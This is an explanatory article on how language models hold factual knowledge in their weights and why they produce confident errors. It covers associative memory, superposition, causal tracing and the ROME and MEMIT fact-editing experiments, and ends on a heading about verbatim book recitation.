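# How language models store knowledge in their weights, and why they make confident errors

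## How a fact can be held in weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its weights, often billions of them, so that the piece that really came next gets a higher probability. The finished model can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without a table of facts, a document or a search result to consult. What a model can recall from its weights alone is usually called parametric memory. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from contextual memory, which builds up during a conversation, and external memory, which is held in a document store.

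The same weights also produce false answers. A model may credit a novel to the wrong author as readily as it names Paris. A confident error is a specific false answer that the model gives a high probability or states without hedging, so the term is narrower than the familiar "hallucination". Researchers have proposed several sources for these errors. The model may have learned a false association, stored items may interfere with one another, or the weights may have too little capacity. Training may reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. The model may also fail to detect, or to report, that it lacks the answer. How plausible each explanation is depends partly on how weights can hold a fact.

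### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose parts *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) summarizes. Text enters as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Each token has an embedding, a learned list of numbers, or vector, that represents it inside the model. The list has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3 (Luisto, 2025, *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*).

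Most of what follows relies on one operation on such vectors, the dot product, which measures how much two vectors overlap. It is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For vectors of length one, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they are opposite.

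A transformer passes its vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. The model computes a query vector for each position and takes its dot product with the key vectors of that position and every earlier one. The results become the weights in a weighted sum of those positions' value vectors. In "The capital of France is", the last position can take in information from both "capital" and "France". The second part, called the MLP or feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (one common choice turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each part adds its output to the vector already at that position, so the vector after a given layer, called a hidden state, is a running sum of many contributions.

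After its last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final hidden state with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The probabilities always sum to one, whatever the logits are. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged.

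Output entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures how spread out the token probabilities are, and it is low when one token dominates. It is 0 bits if one token has all the probability, 1 bit for an even split between two tokens and about 3.3 bits for an even split among ten.

### Two pictures of storage

Here, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, capital and Paris. The older and more natural picture of how a machine stores facts is an archive, in which each fact has its own record at its own address. A clerk can read, correct or remove one record without changing the others, and a search for a record that was never filed returns nothing.

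Specialists as well as laypeople compare language models to databases. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) write that language models "act as databases", storing a mapping from George Washington and birth year to 1732 somewhere in their parameters. The description fits well enough for facts that a model recalls reliably.

In distributed storage, by contrast, adding a fact changes many weights, each of which also helps store other facts. Facts have no addresses. The system takes a query as a vector and multiplies it by the weights, which produces an output even when the query is about something that was never stored.

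The distinction is older than language models. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called the scheme with one computing element per entity a local representation. They granted that it is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge, and contrasted it with schemes that have no such one-to-one correspondence. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) had already described a distributed model of human memory, built from many simple units joined by modifiable connections, in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*.

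The best known precursor comes from physics. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network of on/off units in which each stored memory is a stable state. If the network starts in a partial or damaged version of a memory, it settles into the complete one. Hopfield's example was a journal reference. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to recall authors, journal, volume and page, and an ideal memory could recall them even if the name were misspelt.

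Because the network tolerates bad cues, it can also return a memory when the cue points to none. When Hopfield stored five memories in a network of 30 units and started it from random states, about 85% of the runs ended in one of those memories. Another 10% ended in stable states of no obvious meaning.

### A memory made of outer products

The simplest distributed memory that resembles part of a transformer is a single matrix. Suppose a fact is a pair of vectors, a key k and a value v; the key might stand for "capital of France" and the value for "Paris". Their outer product, written vkᵀ, is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. Multiply this matrix by a query vector q and the result is

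(vkᵀ)q = (k·q)v.

Out comes the value, scaled by the overlap between the query and the key. If the key has length one and the query equals the key, the value comes out exactly. To store several facts, add their outer products into one matrix:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …, so that Wq = (k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂ + (k₃·q)v₃ + …

Querying with a stored key k₁ gives v₁, the correct value, as the first term. Every other term is another fact's value, weighted by the overlap between that fact's key and k₁. These other terms vanish if the keys are orthogonal, but otherwise they distort the retrieved value, which is called interference or cross-talk.

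*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) traces this construction to Teuvo Kohonen's correlation matrix memory, one of the earliest formal models of its kind, and notes that a generalised version can implement the attention operation of transformers. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) explains, for the layers of an image generator, that a new association can be stored without any interference only if its key is orthogonal to all the earlier keys, so a matrix with N columns can hold at most N associations this way.

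A small example deliberately breaks that condition. The three values v₁, v₂ and v₃ are orthonormal, meaning they have length one and are at right angles to one another. Their keys are k₁ = (1, 0), k₂ = (0, 1) and k₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Three keys cannot all be orthogonal in two dimensions, and k₃ overlaps with both of the others. The score of each answer is the dot product of its value with Wq. Because the values are orthonormal, this equals the dot product of its key with the query. Multiplying the scores by 10 and applying softmax gives the following results.

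| Query | Score of v₁ | Score of v₂ | Score of v₃ | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | v₁, 98% |
| k₂ = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | v₂, 88% |
| k₃ = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | v₃, 87% |
| (0.8, 0.6), never stored | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.96 | v₃, 81% |
| (−1, 0), never stored | −1 | 0 | −0.6 | v₂, 99.7% |
| k₃, after deletion of v₃k₃ᵀ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | v₂, 88% |

All three stored facts come back correctly despite the overlap. But the key (0.8, 0.6), which belongs to no fact, returns v₃ with 81%, while the genuine recall of v₃ gets only 87%. The two percentages alone would give a reader little basis for telling which result is a stored fact.

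In the fifth row, the query (−1, 0) has no positive overlap with any stored key, yet v₂ gets almost all the probability. Its score is zero, but the other two scores are negative, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In this memory, the zero vector is the only query that spreads the probability evenly.

Deleting a fact also works differently than it does in an archive. Subtracting v₃k₃ᵀ removes the third fact completely, and the correct answers to k₁ and k₂ still rank first. But querying with k₃ still produces an answer, now v₂ at 88%, which is slightly more than the correct answer ever had.

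The scale of 10 is arbitrary, but the probabilities depend heavily on it. At a scale of 1, the never-stored key (0.8, 0.6) gives v₃ a probability of only 39%. At a scale of 30, it gives v₃ 99.2%, close to the 99.8% that the real key k₃ gives. Multiplying W by three has the same effect as raising the scale from 10 to 30, and it makes all three correct answers more probable. Training only on the stored facts will therefore favour larger weights, which also increase confidence in the invented answer.

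Bietti and colleagues show why ordinary training can produce these outer products without anyone writing them in by hand. With the embeddings held fixed, each step of gradient descent (the standard procedure of small corrections to the weights) adds the outer product of the correct next token's output vector and the current token's embedding, in proportion to how far the predicted probability fell short. It also subtracts the corresponding products for tokens whose predicted probability was too high. The result is a weighted sum of outer products. If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, the probabilities at the end of training approximately match the frequencies in the data. A query that never occurs in training gets no corrections of its own.

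Such a memory can also fail for reasons other than interference. Nichani and colleagues analysed the training of a simplified attention model on pairs of subject and relation, and proved that it passes through what they call a "hallucination" stage, in which the output depends only on the relation. When prompted for a country's capital, a model at that stage would output a capital, but which one would not depend on the country.

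### What the toy leaves out

Above all, the toy model cannot answer "I don't know", because softmax must divide all the probability among its three possible outputs. This limitation comes from how the memory is read and is not inherent in distributed storage. In the example, every stored key gives its own value a score of exactly 1, while the unfamiliar query (0.8, 0.6) gives no value a score above 0.96. A cut-off at 0.98, applied to the scores before softmax, would separate them. The scores therefore contain the information needed to tell them apart, though the margin is thin and the cut-off would soon stop working with more facts or longer query vectors.

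A distributed memory can respond to unfamiliar input without inventing an answer, provided that somebody designs in such a response or training produces one. Hopfield wrote that his network is a "forced categorizer" when its thresholds are zero. If he raised the thresholds uniformly, the state with every unit off also became a likely resting point, and the network settled there when its starting state did not sufficiently resemble any memory. He read this as positive recognition that the input was unfamiliar. Even when he overloaded a network of 100 units with 500 memories, so that none of them was stable, he could usually tell familiar starting states from unfamiliar ones, because the network changed faster at first when the state was unfamiliar.

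In a language model, "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other. For the model to give that answer, its tokens need higher logits than alternatives such as "Paris" and "Lyon", and whether this happens when it should depends on training.

The toy also has only a single, linear matrix. When a linear memory receives the sum of two vectors, it returns the sum of what each retrieves separately. Given "France" plus "capital", it returns everything linked to France added to everything linked to capitals. Paris is linked to both and may well come out on top, but the memory cannot treat the combination as a separate key. Bietti and colleagues point to the nonlinear function in the MLP layer as one remedy. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats the MLP layer as a transformer's long-term memory and attention as its short-term memory, which the system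 discards when it has finished its output. Experiments on real models lend some support to the view that MLP layers act as long-term memory.

The division of labour need not be strict, though. Nichani and colleagues built a task in which a subject token and a relation token appear among irrelevant tokens, and proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question correctly if it has enough weights in either its attention or its MLP to store the facts.

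Finally, the toy model takes its keys as given and arbitrary. This assumption defines associative memory, in which a weight matrix links nearly unrelated keys to values. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts associative memory with geometric memory, in which the arrangement of the embeddings itself encodes the facts.

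### More directions than dimensions

Two dimensions are very cramped, and real models have thousands. The difference is large enough to change the character of the memory.

Superposition means that several vectors are added together in one space and each can be approximately recovered. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the usual reference, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the term for a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. They trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

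When features are represented by directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of about 0.31, so activating one feature also produces a weak signal for its neighbours. This interference is tolerable if features are rarely active, because two are then unlikely to be active at once, and a nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of interference.

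*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes two features as interfering whenever the dot product of their directions is nonzero. It treats positive dot products as the harmful ones, because they let spurious activity corrupt what the network reads back. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), features that are frequent, important or in need of precision tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones can be packed together with less harm. If facts behave like features in this respect, which is a guess, obscure facts would suffer most from interference. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy model carries over to real networks.

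High dimensions help because random directions in them are almost orthogonal. The dot product of two random vectors of length one in d dimensions is a sum of d products, each around 1/d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The products mostly cancel, so the typical size of the sum is 1/√d, which is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.036 in 768 and 0.009 in 12,288.

Elhage and colleagues cite the result that the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. This holds in the limit, but the theorem behind it, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, gives only a weak guarantee at the size of smaller models. Luisto calculated that applying it directly guarantees only about 13 directions in 768 dimensions, even if cosines up to one third are allowed, although 768 exactly orthogonal directions always exist. His numerical searches found 8,000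 directions in 768 dimensions with no cosine larger than 0.082 in absolute value, though nobody knows how close that is to the maximum.

This slack lets an outer-product memory hold many more facts. If N facts have random keys and random values in d dimensions and we query one of them, the correct answer scores about 1. A wrong answer gets about 1/√d from its own key and only about 1/d from each of the other facts, because each of those contributions is a product of two small overlaps. Their signs vary, so N of them add up to roughly √N/d. The noise stays small as long as N is well below d², the number of weights in the matrix.

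Nichani and colleagues formalize this reasoning by proving that, if each key has its own value, the number of associations the matrix can recall without error grows in proportion to d², apart from logarithmic factors. With exactly orthogonal keys, the limit would be d. Hopfield's network could store only about 0.15 memories per unit before errors became severe, partly because it had to reproduce every unit of each memory, while the matrix only has to rank the right answer first in a fixed list.

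A memory can thus recall stored facts perfectly even when they share weights and overlap pervasively. This supports the archive view, and so does the weak overlap in higher dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a random unfamiliar query overlaps with each stored key by only about 0.04. At the toy example's scale of 10, nearly all the resulting logits would lie within one or two units of each other. With thousands of possible answers, none would dominate, and the memory would return almost nothing. The two-dimensional example therefore exaggerates how easily interference produces a confident false answer, which requires a query that resembles a stored key or a much steeper softmax.

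Real embeddings overlap more than random vectors do. Luisto measured the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings in several models and found that most are positive, with a mean of 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT. Overlap that is the same for every pair does limited damage, because it raises all the scores together and softmax cancels it. Softmax does not cancel the variation around the mean, which in the smallest GPT-2 is 0.054, about one and a half times what random directions would show. These figures are only for input embeddings. The hidden states that act as keys deeper in the model could overlap more, and probably do for related subjects.

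### Three meanings of "confident"

The toy's 81% is a token probability, and this is only one of the things people mean when they call a model confident.

Token probability and output entropy describe the model's distribution over the next token. They are exact and easy to read where the developer exposes them, but they don't always track the model's confidence in a fact. A model that has the author of *Middlemarch* right may still divide its probability between "George Eliot", "Mary Ann Evans" and "The novel", and so look unsure. An answer of several tokens can look more certain than it is if only the later tokens are checked. A model may give a first name only 30% probability and then, after generating it, give the matching famous surname 99%.

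A score on a claim is a single number assigned to a finished statement, such as "George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*". The number may be the probability that the model gives to "true" over "false" when asked, or the output of a small classifier that researchers have trained on the model's hidden states. Such a score avoids the trouble with paraphrase, but it only measures how the model rates a sentence supplied to it. A model can reject a false statement that it would have produced itself when completing text. A classifier may also extract information that the model does not use.

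Most readers see only the model's wording, such as "certainly", "I believe", or no qualification at all. This wording can express more or less confidence than the probabilities support. If a model spreads its probability evenly over ten surnames, the program that generates the text picks one at random, and the resulting sentence names that person as if there were no alternative. Conversely, a model trained to be cautious may put "I'm not entirely sure, but" before an answer to which it gives 99% probability. An experiment that finds low entropy behind a false answer therefore doesn't show that the model would state it without hedging, and a false answer stated bluntly isn't evidence of low entropy.

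## Editing one fact: the Eiffel Tower experiments

If a language model stores facts even roughly the way an archive does, we should be able to find a single fact in its weights and change it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to do this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

In the best-known result, shown on the project's web page, Meng and colleagues altered one weight matrix of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to teach it that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Besides repeating that claim, the edited model treated the tower as being in Rome when a prompt concerned travel there from Berlin, and it suggested places in Rome when asked about nearby sights. No other experiment makes a stronger case that models store facts in places researchers can find, though the strength of that case depends on what the edit changed.

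### Two readings of an MLP layer

The edit builds on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which wrote the MLP layer as FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V. Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The layer takes the dot product of the incoming vector x with each key, applies the nonlinear function f, and uses the result as the weight of that key's value in the output. Without f, this would be the outer-product memory described earlier.

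To find out what the keys respond to, researchers sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys per layer. For each sampled key, they retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns in those texts. The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys. In the lower layers, the texts often shared only a last word, such as "substitutes". One key in the top layer responded to passages about television shows.

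A key for television shows is less specific than a record that Paris is the capital of France, and the values resembled individual facts even less. In the upper layers, a value's most probable token matched the word that followed the text that most strongly activated its key in at most about 3.5% of cases. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but very low for a look-up table. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of the examples, the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any value that contributed to it.

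Meng and colleagues instead treated the whole second matrix of the same layer as a linear associative memory, in which a key is the entire pattern of activity that reaches the matrix. In this interpretation, each fact could have its own key and value even though no single neuron holds it.

### Tracing a fact

Before editing anything, the researchers looked for the place where a model retrieves a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs one prompt several times, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

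1. In the clean run, the researchers record the hidden state at every position and every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they corrupt the subject again but put back one recorded hidden state, at one position and one layer, and let the model compute the rest from there.

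If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carried information the answer depends on. Repeating the third step for every position and layer maps where that information passes.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 points. States in the final layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

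The effect at the earlier site seemed to come from the MLP layers. Restoring their contributions there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers then froze the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring a hidden state from the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one from a higher layer helped about as much as before. So the middle MLP layers appear to turn the name "Space Needle" into something later layers can use to get "Seattle".

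The tracing is less precise than this makes it sound. *But is it really in Rome?*, an informal investigation posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the tracing code restores ten consecutive layers when it tests the MLP contributions, so it can identify a range of layers but not a single layer.

### Writing Rome into a matrix

The editing method is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing, and it needs a key and a value. For the key, k\*, the researchers take the activity that reaches the second MLP matrix at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over several texts that end with the name. For the value, v\*, they search by gradient descent for a vector that makes the model predict "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages vectors that also change how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a". They then replace the old matrix W with

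Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the denominator of Λ cancels and the old output Wk\* drops out. The edit is called "rank-one" because the matrix added to W is a single outer product. The matrix C, estimated from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia, describes how the keys of ordinary text are distributed. Its inverse reduces the change in directions that other keys use heavily. Of all the matrices that map k\* to v\*, Ŵ fits the existing key-value pairs with the least squared error.

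The edit still shifts the output for any other key k by Λ multiplied by the dot product of C⁻¹k\* and k, where k\* is the Eiffel Tower's key. The larger this dot product is for another subject's key, the further the output for that subject moves towards Rome.

Meng and colleagues measured this leakage with CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. Each statement comes with paraphrases and with prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the true attribute. For the Eiffel Tower, a neighbour might be the Louvre, which the edited model should still place in Paris. The first two columns below give the percentage of prompts on which the new, false answer was more probable than the true one. The last column gives the percentage of neighbour prompts on which the true answer remained more probable.

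| Model and method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
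| GPT-J, fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning without the cap spread the new answer to the neighbours, and fine-tuning with the cap failed to carry it over to other wordings. ROME largely avoided both problems. The neighbours' score fell by only 2.7 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J, which would be unlikely if every fact were entangled with every other.

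Each of these edits also creates a confident error, in the sense that the model assigns a high probability to the false answer. On the edited statements in GPT-2 XL, the false answer's probability was on average 97.9 percentage points higher than the true one's. A false association in the weights is therefore enough to produce such an error, even without interference, limited capacity or a tendency to guess.

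When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, though neither claim was part of the edit. They warned that even a successfully edited model will generate plausible new claims that have no basis in evidence.

### From the name to the answer

Causal tracing did not show how a model gets from the subject's name to the one attribute that the prompt asks for. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct completion is "Apple". They arrived at a three-step account.

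The model first enriches the subject. As the last token of the name passes through the early layers, the MLP layers add information about the subject to its hidden state. To see what a hidden state contained, the researchers converted it into token probabilities as though it came from the final layer. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared among the less common words of Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero cut that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. (The conversion into tokens is only approximate, especially in early layers.)

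Next, attention passes the relation to the last position of the prompt. Blocking attention from that position to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but that effect peaked in later layers, so the relation seems to arrive before the information about the subject.

In the last step, attention extracts the attribute. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the model's final answer was the token ranked highest by the attention output in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for the MLP layers. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state.

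If this account is right, the MLP layers retrieve something closer to a collection of facts about the subject than a single fact. In "Beats Music is owned by", the name comes before the relation, so the early layers must supply information about the company without any indication of which facts the prompt will need.

Attention layers also hold some facts. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) whose own weights linked the subject to the attribute. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads. The balance between MLP and attention layers also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-type models, but finds factual associations concentrated more in attention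 in models based on Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Does the trace show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues had a good reason to think they had found where the model stored facts. On average across many facts, their edits carried over to new wordings best when made in the middle layers that causal tracing had picked out. When they edited attention in later layers instead, the model repeated the new statement but did not generalize it.

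Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the match also held for individual facts. If it did, each fact should be easiest to edit at the layer where its own trace peaks, whether that is layer 5 or layer 17. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J got right and applied ROME to each at nine different layers. They measured success by how far an edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

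The match between the strength of the trace and the success of the edit disappeared. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the trace raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts also seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for such edits, but the edits still worked on them.

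This result calls for a little caution because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for the trace to explain, and much of it presumably came from the last layer. But Hase and colleagues report the same result with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. They also tried four variants of the editing task. In the one closest to causal tracing, the edit had to restore the true answer after noise had obscured the subject. In this variant, the trace was somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

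An edit can work even at a layer that didn't store the original fact, because later layers receive only the running total in the hidden state, with no record of which layer contributed what. A large enough contribution towards "Rome" can outweigh "Paris" wherever "Paris" came from. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. A successful edit therefore proves that a fact can be written at a particular layer, but not that the old fact was stored there.

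A fact edited with ROME is easier to locate in the weights than one learned in ordinary training. ROME adds a single outer product to one matrix, which leaves a recognizable mark. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use that mark to identify the edited layer and the relation that the edit changed. Facts learned in training come from many small corrections across all the layers, and nobody has shown that these leave a similarly recognizable mark.

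### What else should change

Someone who learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome will conclude that it is in Italy and no longer in Paris. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such consequences ripple effects and introduces a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. The best results on it came from a simple method that states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The model can therefore infer the consequences of a new fact stated in the prompt, but editing its weights doesn't provide what it needs to make those inferences.

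*But is it really in Rome?* reports tests of this, mostly on GPT-2. After the edit, a prompt containing the words "Eiffel Tower" produced text about Rome. A prompt about Rome that didn't name the tower produced the Colosseum, as though the edit had not been made, and a prompt about Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. In another test, the edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model then gave English when the prompt named her and French when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

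The right consequences of an edit are not always obvious, however. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that makes Reggie Miller, not Michael Jordan, the winner of the 1998 award for most valuable player in American basketball. It is unclear whether the model should then also put Miller on Jordan's team, the Chicago Bulls. A low score on implied facts partly reflects how the test's writers decided such cases.

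Evidence from more recent models is patchy. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used the RippleEdits benchmark to test 100 single edits about popular subjects on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and at least two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The benchmark first checks whether the edit itself took hold, and between 18 and 99 of the edits passed, depending on the condition. Only those edits were scored on implied and neighbouring facts, so the scores cover a different set of facts in each condition, and a method that fails on hard edits may look better as a result. The benchmark also tests only isolated edits with short factual prompts, so it doesn't measure how an edited model would handle the long and varied questions of real users.

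### One direction at a time

The Colosseum result occurs because the edit works in only one direction. It stored a key, k, for the Eiffel Tower and a value, v, that leads to Rome. Retrieving k from v would take the transposed matrix, kvᵀ, which the edit didn't add. Meng and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their paper. For example, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits.

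Ordinary training can produce a similar failure, called the reversal curse, in which a model learns a fact from A to B but fails when the question starts from B. ROME stores only one direction by design, whereas training could in principle store both. The curse is unsurprising if the model's weights act as an associative memory, because each correction during training strengthens the path from the earlier words to the word that followed.

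The reversal curse rules out the idea that a model's memory works like a database that can be searched by any field, but it could still work like an archive filed only by subject. A clerk with a drawer for each monument can look up the city of the Eiffel Tower at once, but would have to open every drawer to find the monuments of Rome.

### A ring that breaks

So far we have treated each fact as a separate key-value pair, but many facts depend on one another. For example, if May follows April and June follows May, then June comes two months after April. Nishi and colleagues studied how an edit affects facts related in this way.

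They invented a world of 2,048 entities and arranged them in three rings, each in random order. In each ring, eight relations linked every entity to its neighbours one to four steps away, clockwise and anticlockwise. They then trained a small two-layer transformer on random walks through this world, which are sequences of alternating entities and relations.

The model recalled between 94% and 99% of the training facts, depending on the ring. It did equally well on some relations that the researchers had included only inside longer chains, never as direct statements, such as a step anticlockwise where the text directly stated only the step clockwise. When the researchers projected the hidden states into two dimensions, the entities lay in a ring in the right order. This model had evidently avoided the reversal curse, apparently because it had learned where the entities lie relative to one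 another and could read the ring in either direction.

Then they edited single facts with ROME. The distance of an edit is the number of steps around the ring between the old answer and the new one. They tried 25 false edits at each distance and checked facts that ROME was configured to preserve, taken from another ring.

| Distance of the edit | Change in recall of facts to be preserved, in percentage points | Distortion |
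|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.84 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.32 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.28 |

The distortion measure is ‖D\* − D‖ / ‖D‖, where D and D\* are the tables of the model's distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Among these corrections, distortion explained about 90% of the variance in the loss of accuracy. Nishi and colleagues call the effect representation shattering. They consider their results compelling evidence that the distortion causes the loss, but do not claim a formal proof.

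Moving one entity two steps along one ring corrupted most of the model's facts about two other rings, whereas changing one record in an archive leaves the others intact. But the model was tiny, and all its facts were about rings over the same entities. A large model edited to move the Eiffel Tower has much more capacity, and most of what it stores has little to do with towers.

Nishi and colleagues therefore turned to pretrained models. The hidden states for the twelve months form a ring in Llama 3.1, and they tried to break a similar ring in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They inserted false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another, with answers one, two or three months too early. The further off the answers were, the more the ring deformed and the more the model's accuracy fell on MMLU-Redux, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. They report similar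 results for Mamba, which does not use the transformer's attention.

The researchers made 36 edits covering every month, rather than a single edit, because earlier studies had detected damage in real models most consistently after many edits in a row. They used MEMIT, a successor to ROME built for large numbers of edits. The edits themselves come close to requiring a bent ring of months, so the drop on an unrelated test is better evidence of collateral damage. That drop was gradual, and the model did not collapse as the toy model had.

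### How much the keys overlap

Whether an edit to one fact affects others depends on how much their keys overlap. In *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?*, Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli (2025) computed the angles between the vectors that reach the second MLP matrix, which ROME uses as keys. For text in general, the keys were fairly close to orthogonal, with minimal interference between them, which suggests that an edit to one fact should leave most others intact.

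The keys at subject tokens, the ones that matter for recalling facts, were significantly less orthogonal. Gupta and colleagues conclude that editing a fact may unintentionally affect related knowledge. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise proposes that unwanted side effects come mainly from correlations between the model's internal vectors.

*But is it really in Rome?* describes an edit to GPT-2 that made cheese come from something other than milk. The edit seemed at first not to affect the French word "fromage". But when the author compared probabilities before and after the edit, "milk" had become less probable for every related word tested, including "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda". In most cases the shift was too small to change the top answer, so a test that looked only at the top answer would have missed it.

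This may also be why single edits seem to do little damage while long series of them do harm. One edit shifts the neighbours slightly but leaves nearly all of their answers unchanged, as the CounterFact scores show. The shifts add up with more edits, and eventually some answers change. According to the same author, ROME could handle only about ten edits before the model's performance degraded. MEMIT, which spreads each change over five or six layers, can make thousands of edits.

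## Reciting a book word for word

The Eiffel Tower edits changed answers that were only a word or two long. Some models can also reproduce page after page of a published book, which looks more like retrieval from an archive than anything else they do.

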